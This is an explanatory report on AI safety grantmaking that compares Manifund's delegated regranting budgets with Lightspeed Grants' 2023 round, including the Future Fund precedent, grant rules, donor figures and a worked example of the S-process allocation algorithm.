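# Manifund Regranting and Lightspeed Grants in AI Safety Funding

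## Why were small delegated grant budgets tried after 2022?

Manifund's regranting programme and Lightspeed Grants both started in mid-2023 as attempts to change who decides on grants for AI safety, the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Manifund, a US charity with a public grantmaking website, gives individual experts their own budgets to fund projects they choose. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, held one round of Lightspeed Grants in 2023, in which about five evaluators allocated donors' money. Lightcone opened a successor, Lightcone Commons, in 2026.

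Both programmes are small compared with Coefficient Giving, the biggest AI safety funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running table of the field's donors, lists $400 million of giving in 2025 for Coefficient Giving and $6 million for Manifund, along with a projected $20 million from Lightcone Commons in 2026. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, already dominated the field when the two programmes began.

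### How a project got money in 2022 and 2023

AI safety work outside companies and universities depended on a few philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, employed staff to investigate grants and typically gave organisations hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at a time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran grant rounds funded mostly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It gave roughly $18 million in 2022, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023).

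Individuals and new projects more often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where a few fund managers, several of them part-time, made small grants. The fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million over the sixteen months to that date, or about $37,000 each. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of LTFF's money in 2022, so a researcher who applied to both was partly asking the same donor twice.

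SFF took applications in rounds, usually two a year, while LTFF took them all year. In a round, a funder accepts applications until a closing date, judges them together and then announces its decisions. This lets the funder compare projects side by side, but someone who has an idea the week after the deadline must wait for the next round or look elsewhere.

After a grant was approved, the money still had to reach the researcher. American donors get a tax deduction for gifts to registered charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations after a section of the tax code, but not for gifts to individuals. Fiscal sponsorship solves this by having a registered charity receive and pay out money for a person or project without charitable status. The charity checks that the work has a charitable purpose and usually keeps a fee. Even LTFF was a sponsored project of the Effective Ventures charities. Lightspeed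 sent successful applicants without a charity to Hack Club Bank, an outside sponsor, while Manifund used a registered charity of its own.

### The Future Fund's trial of regranting

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to another person, called a regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. Each grant from the budget is a regrant. In its July 2023 launch post, Manifund credited the model to the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency businesses.

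The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*), but it had a very small staff. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) gave the reason for delegating: "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." The staff invited a first cohort of 21 people and looked for regrantors with ideas the fund was likely to miss. They leaned towards people without easy access to money and warned that they would be less willing to approve grants to organisations that the usual funders already supported.

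Regrantors found the projects and dealt with the recipients. Future Fund staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants. Any budget unspent after six months lapsed.

By its June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had set aside over $100 million for more than 100 regrantors, with individual budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, including 60 related to AI worth $11 million. The fund was testing two other funding channels at the same time so its staff could compare the channels.

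| Future Fund channel, to mid-2022 | Grants and investments | Money | Staff's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | The model they were most excited about |
| Open call for applications | 69, from over 1,700 applications | about $26M | Fine, but costly in staff time |
| Grants that staff found themselves | 25 | about $73M | Good grants, most of which others would have funded anyway |

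The staff judged that most regrants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, and that regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. In one case that shows regranting at its best, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, while Leach still had an open offer from a law firm, and he took the biosecurity work.

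The staff gave their own programme these ratings before most of the funded work had produced anything. They also estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. This reassured them about waste, and it also suggests that the regrantors contributed more by finding projects than by judging them differently from the staff.

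The money was also spread less widely than one would expect from the number of regrantors, because more than half of them had made no grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, while the 110 grants below $50,000 totaled only $2 million. One $5 million grant to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of language models, made up nearly half of the AI total.

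Manifund later wrote that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through regranting. That matches the amount the fund set aside but looks far too high for the amount it spent. The fund's total across all channels was about $132 million in the June update and $160 million on 1 September, by Kahn's account. If the two totals count the same things, regrantors could have distributed at most about $59 million by September, one month before the trial was due to end.

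### The collapse and the gap

The Future Fund had promised a systematic review of regranting for the autumn. On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's team resigned the same day. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some university researchers never received money they had been promised, and others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

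Other funders did not automatically replace the lost money. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy's response that November, announced a pause on most new longtermist grants, except for urgent requests. Longtermist grants are meant to improve the far future, and the category then included AI safety. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse, but it promised them no money and said Open Philanthropy expected to apply a higher standard than before.

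LTFF raised its bar too. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants. They also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar. In early July 2023, the fund had $992,870 in reserve, about one month of spending at its recent rate.

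Skoglund and Jona described Open Philanthropy's AI teams as limited by staff rather than funds. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker who worked mainly on technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy was recruiting hard that month and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

Handing budgets to outside experts relieves a shortage of grantmakers, but it relieves a shortage of money only if it draws in donors who would not otherwise have given. The Future Fund had tried regranting as a way to spend a lot of money quickly. Its imitators adopted the idea in a year when many good projects could not find funding.

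Skoglund and Jona counted five new grantmaking bodies in 2023, including Manifund and Lightspeed. Four of the five together were committing between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year, though Skoglund and Jona could not tell how much of it was additional. They put the loss from FTX at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year in expected funding. They acknowledge that their survey rests largely on forum posts and anecdote, but the gap between the new funding and the loss is too large for weak sourcing to explain.

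### What the founders wanted to fix

The people behind both programmes had direct experience of the existing funding system. Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market that had received $200,000 from LTFF and a $1 million investment through the Future Fund's regrantors. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightspeed, was a fund manager at LTFF and had also made grants for SFF. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of those who resigned from the Future Fund, later became a Manifund regrantor.

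Besides the Future Fund, Manifund names SFF's speculation grants and Fast Grants as models for its programme. Speculation grants let one person make a fast grant before a round is decided, an approach Lightspeed also borrowed. Fast Grants, a 2020 programme, aimed to get money to scientists working on COVID-19 within days of an application. All these schemes let a funder approve a grant without first assembling a full committee or finishing a round.

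The clearest complaint the two teams shared was that grantmakers responded slowly. Habryka objected that "it can take months to get a response from existing grantmakers", often with no news in between. He thought the delay hurt small experiments most. A researcher who wants to test an idea for a month before deciding how to continue may need two grants, and each application can bring weeks or months of uncertainty. Manifund blamed committees in particular and argued that a single person in charge of a budget could decide faster. Not every applicant waited months, since LTFF reported a median response time of 29 days, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest responses took.

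Lightspeed's founders also complained about donor chicken, a problem Manifund did not raise at its launch. In donor chicken, each funder waits to see whether another will pay first, which delays the project. If two donors like a project that needs $100,000, each would rather the other paid so that it could spend its own $100,000 on something else. Both hold back, and the project cannot hire anyone, although either would have paid if it had been the only donor. Donors who do not talk to each other can also fund the same need twice. Individual budgets do not solve this, since regrantors could also wait for one another to pay. Lightspeed's founders tried to address the problem with a shared procedure for dividing the money.

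The remaining complaint was that too few people made funding decisions. Most of these funders had formed around the effective altruism (EA) movement, and Manifund told donors that regranting "surfaces opportunities that established EA grantmakers might otherwise miss". It also cited William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement and former adviser to the Future Fund, who had suggested regranting as one way to diversify the movement's funding. By 2025 Manifund had added that staff at Open Philanthropy and LTFF were each responsible for hundreds of grants and often too busy to help recipients, whereas a regrantor could offer advice and introductions along with the money.

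Habryka wanted more competition between ways of distributing money for Tallinn and other donors. Lightspeed chose evaluators who had no part in the SFF rounds just before and after it, so a project that SFF had rejected was judged by different people. Tallinn was still the main donor, so the round broadened the group of evaluators more than the group of funders.

A commenter with experience at LTFF, replying to Manifund's announcement, preferred that fund's practice of averaging its managers' votes to letting one person decide, and warned that regrantors might struggle to spend their budgets at all. Manifund acknowledged that grantmaking had so far gone more slowly than expected. It agreed that voting made sense for grants above perhaps $100,000, but for grants below about $20,000 it would lean towards speed. They disagreed about whether a second opinion prevents enough bad grants to justify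 the delay, which depends on how much the first person already knows.

All these schemes therefore emphasized what the Future Fund called "local knowledge". A regrantor may have worked with an applicant, read an unpublished draft or heard that a good researcher is about to take another job. An officer at a large foundation would need weeks to learn as much, and may never hear of the project. The claim to be tested is that a person with local knowledge and a small budget will fund good projects that a large funder misses or reaches late. Testing it requires showing both that the projects were good and that large funders would not have supported them as soon, if at all. If LTFF would have paid for the same work a month later, the regrantor's contribution was to fund it a month sooner.

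## How does a Manifund regrant work?

In July 2023 Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a trading firm, committed $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher studying the inner workings of neural networks. The money came from a budget that Manifund had given Abramovitch, which he could spend without a committee's approval. Manifund only had to check the grant before paying.

### From the donor's gift to the researcher

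A donor first gives money to Manifold for Charity, the registered charity behind Manifund. Under the arrangement Manifund described at its launch, the donor divides the gift among regrantors and can later raise the budgets of those who do well. Manifund will divide the money for donors who would rather not choose. Donors cannot veto individual grants, because Manifund thinks the extra coordination would burden everyone without improving the grants much.

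Abramovitch was one of eleven regrantors with budgets of about $50,000 each in 2023. Manifund chose all eleven and funded their budgets mainly with a general support grant from SFF, according to Manifund's review of 2023. An anonymous donor nominated five others, who could each spend up to about $400,000.

Those budgets were ceilings, and together they came to more than Manifund held. The five large ones totaled about $2 million against a pool of $1.4 million, and the eleven small ones about $550,000 against $400,000. Manifund set them this high because it expected some regrantors to withdraw or do little. For most of the year the large regrantors underspent too. Then three of them recommended a burst of grants in the last weeks of December, the pool ran out, and Manifund rejected two recommendations it would otherwise have approved.

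Projects reach regrantors in two ways. Anyone can post a public proposal on the website, stating the minimum needed to begin the work and the amount they would ideally raise. Manifund received 150 of these proposals in 2023. A regrantor can also approach someone first and even write the proposal on that person's behalf, which ordinary donors cannot do. In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker takes credit for getting three grantees to ask for funding at all. One of them, Alexa Pan, came through a small scholarship scheme that Becker and another regrantor, Renan Araujo, set up for people who were from China or had lived there. They invited nine people to apply.

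According to Manifund's review, regrantors generally preferred projects they had initiated themselves, but they also often joined other people's projects. By its count, regrantors initiated 16 grants in 2023 and supported 56.

Abramovitch started Bloom's grant. When regrantors commit money, they publish their reasons beside the proposal, where other regrantors and donors can read them and add funds. Manifund's review of Bloom's grant cites his work maintaining TransformerLens (a popular software package for studying language models), his teaching on a training course, and a recommendation from Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind. A few weeks later a private donor, Dylan Mavrides, gave another $25,000, which brought the project up to its minimum funding, according to Manifund's newsletter that summer.

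Regrantors can also bargain over a project. Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's engineer and a regrantor, offered to add 10% to whatever others gave a proposal by the researcher Jesse Hoogland, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic took up the offer. Regrantors also question applicants in public. On one proposal, Kidd, a regrantor who co-directs the research training programme MATS, asked the applicant how much money he had, how long it would last and where else he had applied.

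Once a project has enough money, the grantee signs an agreement and Manifund reviews the grant. If Manifund approves it, the money goes to the grantee's account on the website, and the grantee withdraws it from there.

Bloom then sent Abramovitch monthly updates, which seems to have been unusual in the first year. In its review, Manifund reported little contact between grantmakers and grantees after most payments and admitted that it offered no further support itself. A regrantor can ask for more. Kidd, for example, asked one grantee to put his key results in a public database. But readers of the site could expect to learn more about why a regrantor funded a project than about how it turned out.

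### What Manifund can refuse

Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason, but it tells regrantors that it will rarely second-guess them. In one version of its rules, Manifund promised to "strongly defer" to their judgement, but in the copy from March 2025 it expected only to "often defer".

The firmest limits come from US charity law. Under Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, a grantee must sign an agreement before the review to spend the money on charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes, to stay out of election campaigns, and not to encourage lawbreaking or give insiders an improper private benefit. The grantee also agrees not to lobby for or against legislation, though in rare cases Manifund removes that clause and keeps its total lobbying spending within the amount that tax law allows a charity.

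Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. For-profit companies can qualify after further checks. Regrantors who want to fund a project they advise face a stricter review, and Manifund generally does not let them pay their own salaries.

Regranting is also unsuitable for some sensitive projects, because Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and grantee, the amount, and the reasons for the grant. It advises applicants with such projects to apply to LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy instead. However, Manifund has not always disclosed everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the research organisation Epoch AI $200,000 for a new AI benchmark, a test for comparing systems, based on a proposal that kept most details confidential. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review published by Manifund, Richardson considered the secrecy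 a drawback of the grant.

None of these checks is an independent assessment of the research. Manifund acknowledged in its review of 2023 that its staff found it hard to judge regrantors' decisions because they lacked the relevant expertise. The two rejections described in the review were due to a shortage of money. The choice of regrantor therefore matters more than anything Manifund does afterwards.

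### Who gets a budget

Manifund looks for "taste, dealflow, and hustle" in regrantors, and wants each to have at least one. Taste is the ability to recognise good people and projects before others do. Dealflow, a term from venture capital, means a steady supply of opportunities, usually through a person's job or contacts. Hustle is the energy to seek out projects and help them along. Manifund would like regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on regranting.

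The concern with time goes back to the first year. The anonymous donor had picked people with excellent credentials, and most of them were busy. Manifund concluded that even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their attention. Hubinger, the exception, made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget.

Manifund took more chances with its own, smaller budgets. It gave several of them to people who had barely made a grant before, reasoning that a few excellent regrantors would make up for the inactive ones and that experienced grantmakers could probably find money for a good project anyway. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, reported in *Manifund: what we're funding (week 1)* (2023) that fifteen people applied for budgets in the first week, of whom Manifund accepted two and shortlisted four. Chen and Weinberg also took $50,000 each, mainly to test the website as regrantors, and some readers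 objected.

One commenter on the launch post made a more basic criticism of the first cohort, arguing that regranting is useful for exploration and that regrantors explore much less if they all move in the same circles. Manifund agreed that the group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and asked for candidates from elsewhere. A regrantor living in Latin America replied that his location had almost no effect on what he funded, and that a range of knowledge and ideas mattered more. If he is right, recruiting from more countries will not be enough unless the new regrantors also know about different projects.

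Many regrantors have worked in the field they fund. The 2023 cohort included Hubinger and Tristan Hume, both of Anthropic. It also included people from OpenAI and several AI safety nonprofits, according to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*. Kidd had a regranting budget while MATS was raising money on Manifund's website.

Manifund published the names and employers of its first ten regrantors for 2025. Only Nanda worked at a large AI laboratory. At least four had received Manifund grants or worked at organisations that had. One of them was Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

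However, the announcement's list of ten regrantors is a poor guide to who spent the money. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, shows 14 people making grants in the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, two of whom gave just $100 each. Three of the ten announced regrantors do not appear. Nanda gave about $450,000 and Ethan Perez of Anthropic $110,000, so two laboratory employees directed over a quarter of the year's money.

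Manifund's wish list for 2026 leans further towards insiders. Seven of the 34 people on it work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including Becker, who has since joined Anthropic. At least five founded or lead organisations that regrantors had already funded. Not everyone on the list had agreed to take part. Manifund welcomes the tilt towards insiders because it wants people whose past choices turned out well to have more money to give.

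Manifund has also relaxed its rule about professional grantmakers, whom it mostly avoided inviting in 2025 because they could already direct money to projects they liked. One exception was Aidan O'Gara of Longview, an organisation that advises large donors. He is one of the three regrantors with no grants on the dashboard. For 2026 Manifund hopes to recruit staff from Coefficient Giving and Longview, arguing that they come across projects too small or too unusual for their employers to fund. That may be true, but a regrantor from Coefficient Giving is less likely to find projects that Coefficient Giving doesn't already know about.

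### Pools and donors by year

Manifund has run a round every year since 2023. Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, a funding application from early 2024, put the first round at $1.9 million and announced a second for that April. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the 2025 announcement and Manifund's appeal for 2026.

| Year | Regrantors and budgets | Pool | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
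| 2023 | 5 with up to about $400K each, 11 with about $50K each | $1.4M and $400K | Anonymous donor; Manifund, mainly from its SFF grant |
| 2024 | Mainly AI safety specialists | $1.5M planned | No donor named |
| 2025 | 13, with budgets from $100K | $2.25M raised by the announcement, about $2M given away | No donor named |
| 2026 (appeal) | 10–15 with $100K each, or 15 with $200K and 20 with $50K | $2M minimum, $5M target | Outside donors; some regrantors to pay for their own budgets |

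The 2024 round is the least documented. Regrantors had given away $5.1 million in total by mid-2026, and subtracting the other two rounds leaves about $1.2 million for 2024. The grants in Richardson's review show that Aschenbrenner and Adam Gleave, who leads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, were still active between the first round and the 2025 announcement, and that Nanda had joined them.

Manifund's plans for 2026 are not settled either. In the appeal, Manifund would use the minimum of $2 million to give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each, with more for those who do well. In the post with the wish list, it would use the same $2 million to give everyone on the list $50,000. The second plan would fund more than twice as many regrantors but leave little to reward those who do well.

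Raising money has been harder than finding people. Manifund had hoped that regrantors who made good grants would attract donors, but in 2023 this hardly happened. Individuals who gave through the website mostly picked projects themselves, although regranting is meant to spare donors that choice. In its review, Manifund called fundraising the main constraint on regranting.

Lightspeed was one of the funders it approached. Within twelve hours of the July 2023 launch, Chen applied to Lightspeed for $500,000 to give budgets to between 5 and 20 "offbeat" individuals, including some with no connection to effective altruism. He budgeted about 60% for new regrantors, 30% to refill the budgets of good ones and 10% for operations. He hoped to move about $10 million by the end of the year. He also hoped three or four regrantors would become full-time grantmakers elsewhere, which he thought might justify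 the whole programme.

Chen suspected that the request fell outside Lightspeed's scope and offered to approach Jaan Tallinn directly. Manifund's review lists the application among the year's unsuccessful pitches, along with one to Open Philanthropy, but doesn't explain why it failed. Manifund sent about $2 million to projects in 2023, a fifth of what Chen had hoped for.

### Donors who make their own choices

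In 2026 Manifund added an option for people with at least $50,000 to give. Manifund calls them self-funded regrantors, although they choose the grants themselves instead of delegating the choice. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor, gets the agreements signed and transfers the money. The alternative for many such donors is a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend gifts to charities. Most of these funds pay only registered charities, so a researcher would have to find a sponsor before the donor could cover their travel or a few months between jobs.

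Manifund particularly wants regrantors who work at AI laboratories to cover part of their own budgets. In its view, laboratory employees have often been among its best regrantors but had little cash of their own. It now expects money from Anthropic and OpenAI staff to flow into AI safety.

Regrantors can also use the money for loans and investments. In 2023 Chen and another regrantor, Isaak Freeman, put $40,000 from their budgets into Lantern Bioworks, a startup working on a bacterium to prevent tooth decay, in exchange for a right to future shares. The same year Manifund made two loans of $300,000, one to Lightcone Infrastructure and the other to AltX, the trading firm of its regrantor Abramovitch. Manifund says it earned a good return on both loans.

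More recent deals are larger. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI safety fund AISTOF, has used Manifund to invest $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and to lend $400,000 to Ink & Switch, a software research lab. Together they come to $1.15 million, more than half of what all the regrantors gave away in the 2025 cycle. When a borrower repays or an investor sells a stake, the proceeds generally go back to the regrantor's Manifund account. Manifund prefers loans and investments to grants for companies, especially from about $100,000 upwards, because it expects a company that owes money or shares to spend more carefully.

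## How did Lightspeed Grants choose projects?

Lightspeed Grants opened on 7 June 2023, a month before Manifund launched its regranting programme. Lightspeed's evaluators judged a whole round of applications at once, and an algorithm combined their separate choices into a single list of grants. A Manifund regrantor, by contrast, can commit money to one project without considering any other.

Habryka (2023), in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million, which was also the planned total for the round. He estimated that the form would take one to two hours, since it asked for little more than a plain description of the project, the people and a rough budget. Lightcone held weekly calls where nervous applicants could fill in the form and ask questions, and applicants could edit their answers after submitting them. People who meant to live on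 the grant had to include their payroll or self-employment taxes. One reader objected that working these out could take much longer than two hours, but Habryka told such applicants to apply anyway.

Lightcone and the donors picked about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and their networks, including how well they knew the applicants and referees. The evaluators therefore brought personal knowledge to the round, though mostly about people already in their circles.

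### A round alongside SFF's

Habryka called Lightspeed a kind of spinoff of SFF. It used SFF's S-process, which Habryka had developed with Tallinn and Andrew Critch, who helps run SFF. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the "S" stands for simulation, because evaluators and donors can see which grants would result from their choices before they commit.

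SFF ran its own round at the same time, with six other evaluators. Both rounds relied mainly on Tallinn's money and attracted many of the same projects, so the organisers settled Lightspeed's amounts first and included them in SFF's calculation to avoid funding the same need twice.

Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could give very different amounts to the same organization. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announcement lists grants to the Center for AI Safety of $16,154 from Lightspeed and $893,000 from SFF. Lightspeed's evaluators may have thought less of the center's work, or they may have expected SFF to pay for it.

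### From opinions to a list of grants

An evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at a project, known as the dollar's marginal value. The first $30,000 might pay a researcher's salary, and the next $30,000 might pay an assistant whom the evaluator considers half as useful. The evaluator draws these estimates as a curve, which can stay level or fall but never rise. The software then repeatedly picks the most valuable dollar left on any of the evaluator's curves, which gives the order in which that evaluator would spend any sum of money.

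Each donor then decides how much money each evaluator should direct. In the launch post, Habryka described what the algorithm does next:

1. It calculates what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollars of a project's budget, it refunds most of the money. If four evaluators each give a project the same $1,000, the project keeps $1,000 and each evaluator gets $750 back.
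3. Each evaluator spends the refund on the next choices in their order, ignoring how the others are spending theirs.
4. The algorithm repeats these steps until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

Suppose evaluators X and Y have $100,000 each. X would give $60,000 to project A, then $40,000 to B, and anything left over to D. Y would give $60,000 to A, then $40,000 to C, then $30,000 to B, and anything left over to E.

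| Pass | X spends | Y spends | Overlap | Refund to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A $60K, B $40K | A $60K, C $40K | $60K on A | $30K |
| 2 | D $30K | B $30K | $30K on B | $15K |
| 3 | D $15K | E $15K | None | $0 |

In the first pass, both evaluators pay for all of A, so each gets back half of the $60,000. In the second, X puts its refund into D, while Y puts $30,000 into B, where X has already committed $40,000. They share the first $30,000 of B's grant, and X pays the last $10,000 alone. Each gets back another $15,000, which X adds to D and Y gives to E. The process then stops because no overlap is left.

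A receives $60,000, B $40,000, C $40,000, D $45,000 and E $15,000, which uses the full $200,000. Without the refunds, A would have received $120,000, twice what either evaluator wanted to give it, and D and E would have received nothing.

SFF's round that autumn used a different version, in which the algorithm let evaluators take turns allocating money. If X and Y took turns with small equal sums, A, B and C would get the same amounts as before, but D and E would get $30,000 each. X would finish paying for B before Y reached it, so Y would contribute nothing to B and have more left for E. Habryka said the team settled on the refund version for Lightspeed after trying many variations. Under that version, evaluators share the cost of a project even when one ranks it higher than another does. Lightspeed's evaluators split an overlap equally, whereas those in the successor programme split it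 in proportion to their total budgets (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

### Why one enthusiast is enough

In the example, C gets its full $40,000 even though X would give it nothing. X can decline to pay for C but cannot vote against it.

A committee that averages scores, as LTFF did, could easily choose differently. Suppose Y gives C 10 out of 10 and X gives it 0, while both give another project, F, a 6. C averages 5 and F averages 6, so the committee would fund F first. In the S-process, F gets nothing as long as both evaluators have projects they like better. Projects that every evaluator loves still do well because the evaluators share the cost and each pays less, as with A. Projects lose out when every evaluator finds them acceptable but none ranks them near the top.

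The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this result. It explained in its 2023 announcement that the process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" (Recommenders are SFF's evaluators). Evaluators who strongly object to a grant can publicly disown it, but nobody did so in that year's SFF round. Donors who prefer a consensus can instead direct their money through a virtual evaluator in SFF's software, which averages everyone's valuations.

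The procedure also gives evaluators a reason to hide which projects they like. If X had left A off the list, Y would have paid all $60,000 for it. X would have spent the whole $100,000 on B and D, so D would have received $60,000 instead of $45,000, and E would have received nothing. This is donor chicken among evaluators. The refunds cannot prevent it because they depend on each evaluator giving an honest list.

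Habryka told Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the safeguard against gaming is that donors make the final decision. Lightspeed's donors could read the evaluators' reasoning and then raise their contribution, cut it or withdraw completely. That should discourage gaming if donors read closely enough to notice a suspicious gap in someone's list, but many donors delegate because they don't have time to read that closely.

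Applicants could have gained from asking for more money. In an earlier version of SFF's software, a project's marginal value fell by default in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. After $50,000, the marginal value of a project that could use $100,000 had fallen by half, while that of a project that could use $1 million had fallen by only 5%. Evaluators could adjust the curve to correct for this, but those who kept the default would favour the larger request.

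An enthusiast also has to find the project first. SFF wants each of its evaluators to read every application. Habryka called this rule "insane" in his conversation with Chen because he thinks evaluators should specialise in the subjects they know. Reading the roughly 600 requests Lightspeed received would take one person 100 hours at ten minutes each. Specialising would save much of that time, though a project might then depend on a single reader.

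### Venture grants

Applicants who could not wait for the round could tick a box to be considered for a venture grant, which one person could approve and pay for immediately. More than 200 people applied for both a venture grant and the main round. Habryka also suggested venture grants for people with several ideas, who could submit their main project to the round and seek fast answers on the others.

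Lightspeed planned to recruit its own venture grantors later, but to start sooner it used SFF's speculation grantors, who already had budgets from SFF funded by Tallinn. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), Aaronson, a computer scientist who writes a popular blog, announced that he had $200,000 to give to charitable organisations "in any way I see fit" and invited applications. SFF's programme began with about $4 million and had grown to about 40 grantors with $20 million by February 2025.

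Lightspeed promised that the round would later judge each venture grant and raise or lower the grantor's budget accordingly. Habryka did not publish a formula, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* sets out the one SFF used by 2025:

*amount added to the grantor's budget = value of the grant × (Tallinn's settlement budget ÷ total value of all the speculation grants being judged)*

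The evaluators in the next round assign the grants' values relative to the best dollar that Tallinn gives in that round. That dollar counts as $1, so a $50,000 grant can be worth at most $50,000. Tallinn chooses the settlement budget, which is the total amount he will use to refill the grantors' budgets.

In SFF's example, a grantor called Alice has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to the fictional Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. The evaluators later value the grant at $33,000. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at three times the value of all the grants, so Alice's budget rises by $99,000 to $249,000. If she is also an evaluator in that round, SFF leaves out her own opinion of the grant.

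Alice therefore has a bigger budget than she started with, although the evaluators thought her grant was worth only two-thirds of its cost. Because Tallinn multiplies the values by three, any grant worth more than a third of its cost increases the grantor's budget. If he only matched the total value, Alice would get $33,000 back and have $183,000, and no grantor could gain. Whether budgets grow or shrink overall depends on how much Tallinn wants to spend, and each grantor's share of the total depends on the evaluators' judgements.

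This rewards grantors for predicting what the next evaluators will like, which may discourage them from backing unusual projects. SFF points out that Alice can still fund a project the evaluators will probably dislike if she accepts a smaller budget afterwards. A grantor can make that choice only a few times.

For the recipient, the fast grant counts towards whatever amount is recommended in the round. For example, a project that gets $50,000 early receives another $30,000 if the recommendation is $80,000. If the recommendation is only $20,000, the project keeps the $50,000 and gets no more.

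The organisation that holds the money can also block grants that need only one grantor's approval. Habryka told Chen in 2026 that SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations, which left about 25 of them without money they had been told to expect. He guessed that this had delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding. Habryka was then planning a rival platform and gave the block as his main reason for starting it, so his account is not neutral.

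### About 600 requests and $9.62 million

Lightspeed received about 600 requests, totaling around $150 million at the applicants' default amounts and $350 million at the maximum they could use. The average default request was about $250,000, nearly seven times LTFF's average grant. The planned $5 million would have covered about 3% of the default total.

Much of that demand came from projects Habryka would not have funded. He went through the applications himself and identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and LTFF. He thought he might have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. At that point he expected to distribute between $5 million and $10 million, which would leave at least a third of the amount he had identified unfunded. His estimate is one person's judgement, and he was also looking for more donors, but he used a standard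 that predated the round rather than lowering it to make the shortage look worse.

In the end Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, slightly more than the $9.16 million from SFF's concurrent round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 95 Lightspeed grants, or about one for every six requests, and divides the money into two tranches. Adding up its figures gives these totals:

| Grants | Number | First tranche | Second tranche |
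|---|---|---|---|
| In both tranches | 51 | $4.74M | $2.04M |
| In the first only | 17 | $0.93M | None |
| In the second only | 27 | None | $1.92M |
| All | 95 | $5.67M | $3.95M |

The first tranche was close to the $5 million Lightspeed had planned to give. Habryka later explained that more money arrived after the decisions, which let the team fund some projects it had rejected. Those projects are presumably among the 27 that received money only in the second tranche. Slightly more of that tranche went to increasing earlier grants than to those 27 projects.

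The S-process makes this kind of expansion fairly easy. Evaluators rank many more projects than they expect to fund, so when a donor adds a million dollars, the algorithm can continue down the same lists without a new round. A rejection could therefore depend as much on the size of the funding pool as on the evaluators' opinion of the project.

SFF's table lists the entire $9.62 million under Tallinn's name, but in the accompanying text SFF calls him only the largest donor. Speculation grants to four of the recipients had already covered about $451,000 of the total Lightspeed recommended.

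## What did the two programmes fund?

Lightspeed recommended an average of about $101,000 per recipient. Manifund's regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects by July 2026, or about $25,000 each, according to Manifund's dashboard. They made 331 separate grants, 146 of them in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026.

The dashboard lists every grant in that cycle, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 announcement lists every Lightspeed award. Adding up each project's money gives this comparison:

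| | Manifund, 2025 cycle | Lightspeed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.98M | $9.62M |
| Projects | 88 | 95 |
| Mean per project | $22,500 | $101,000 |
| Median per project | $7,500 | $54,900 |
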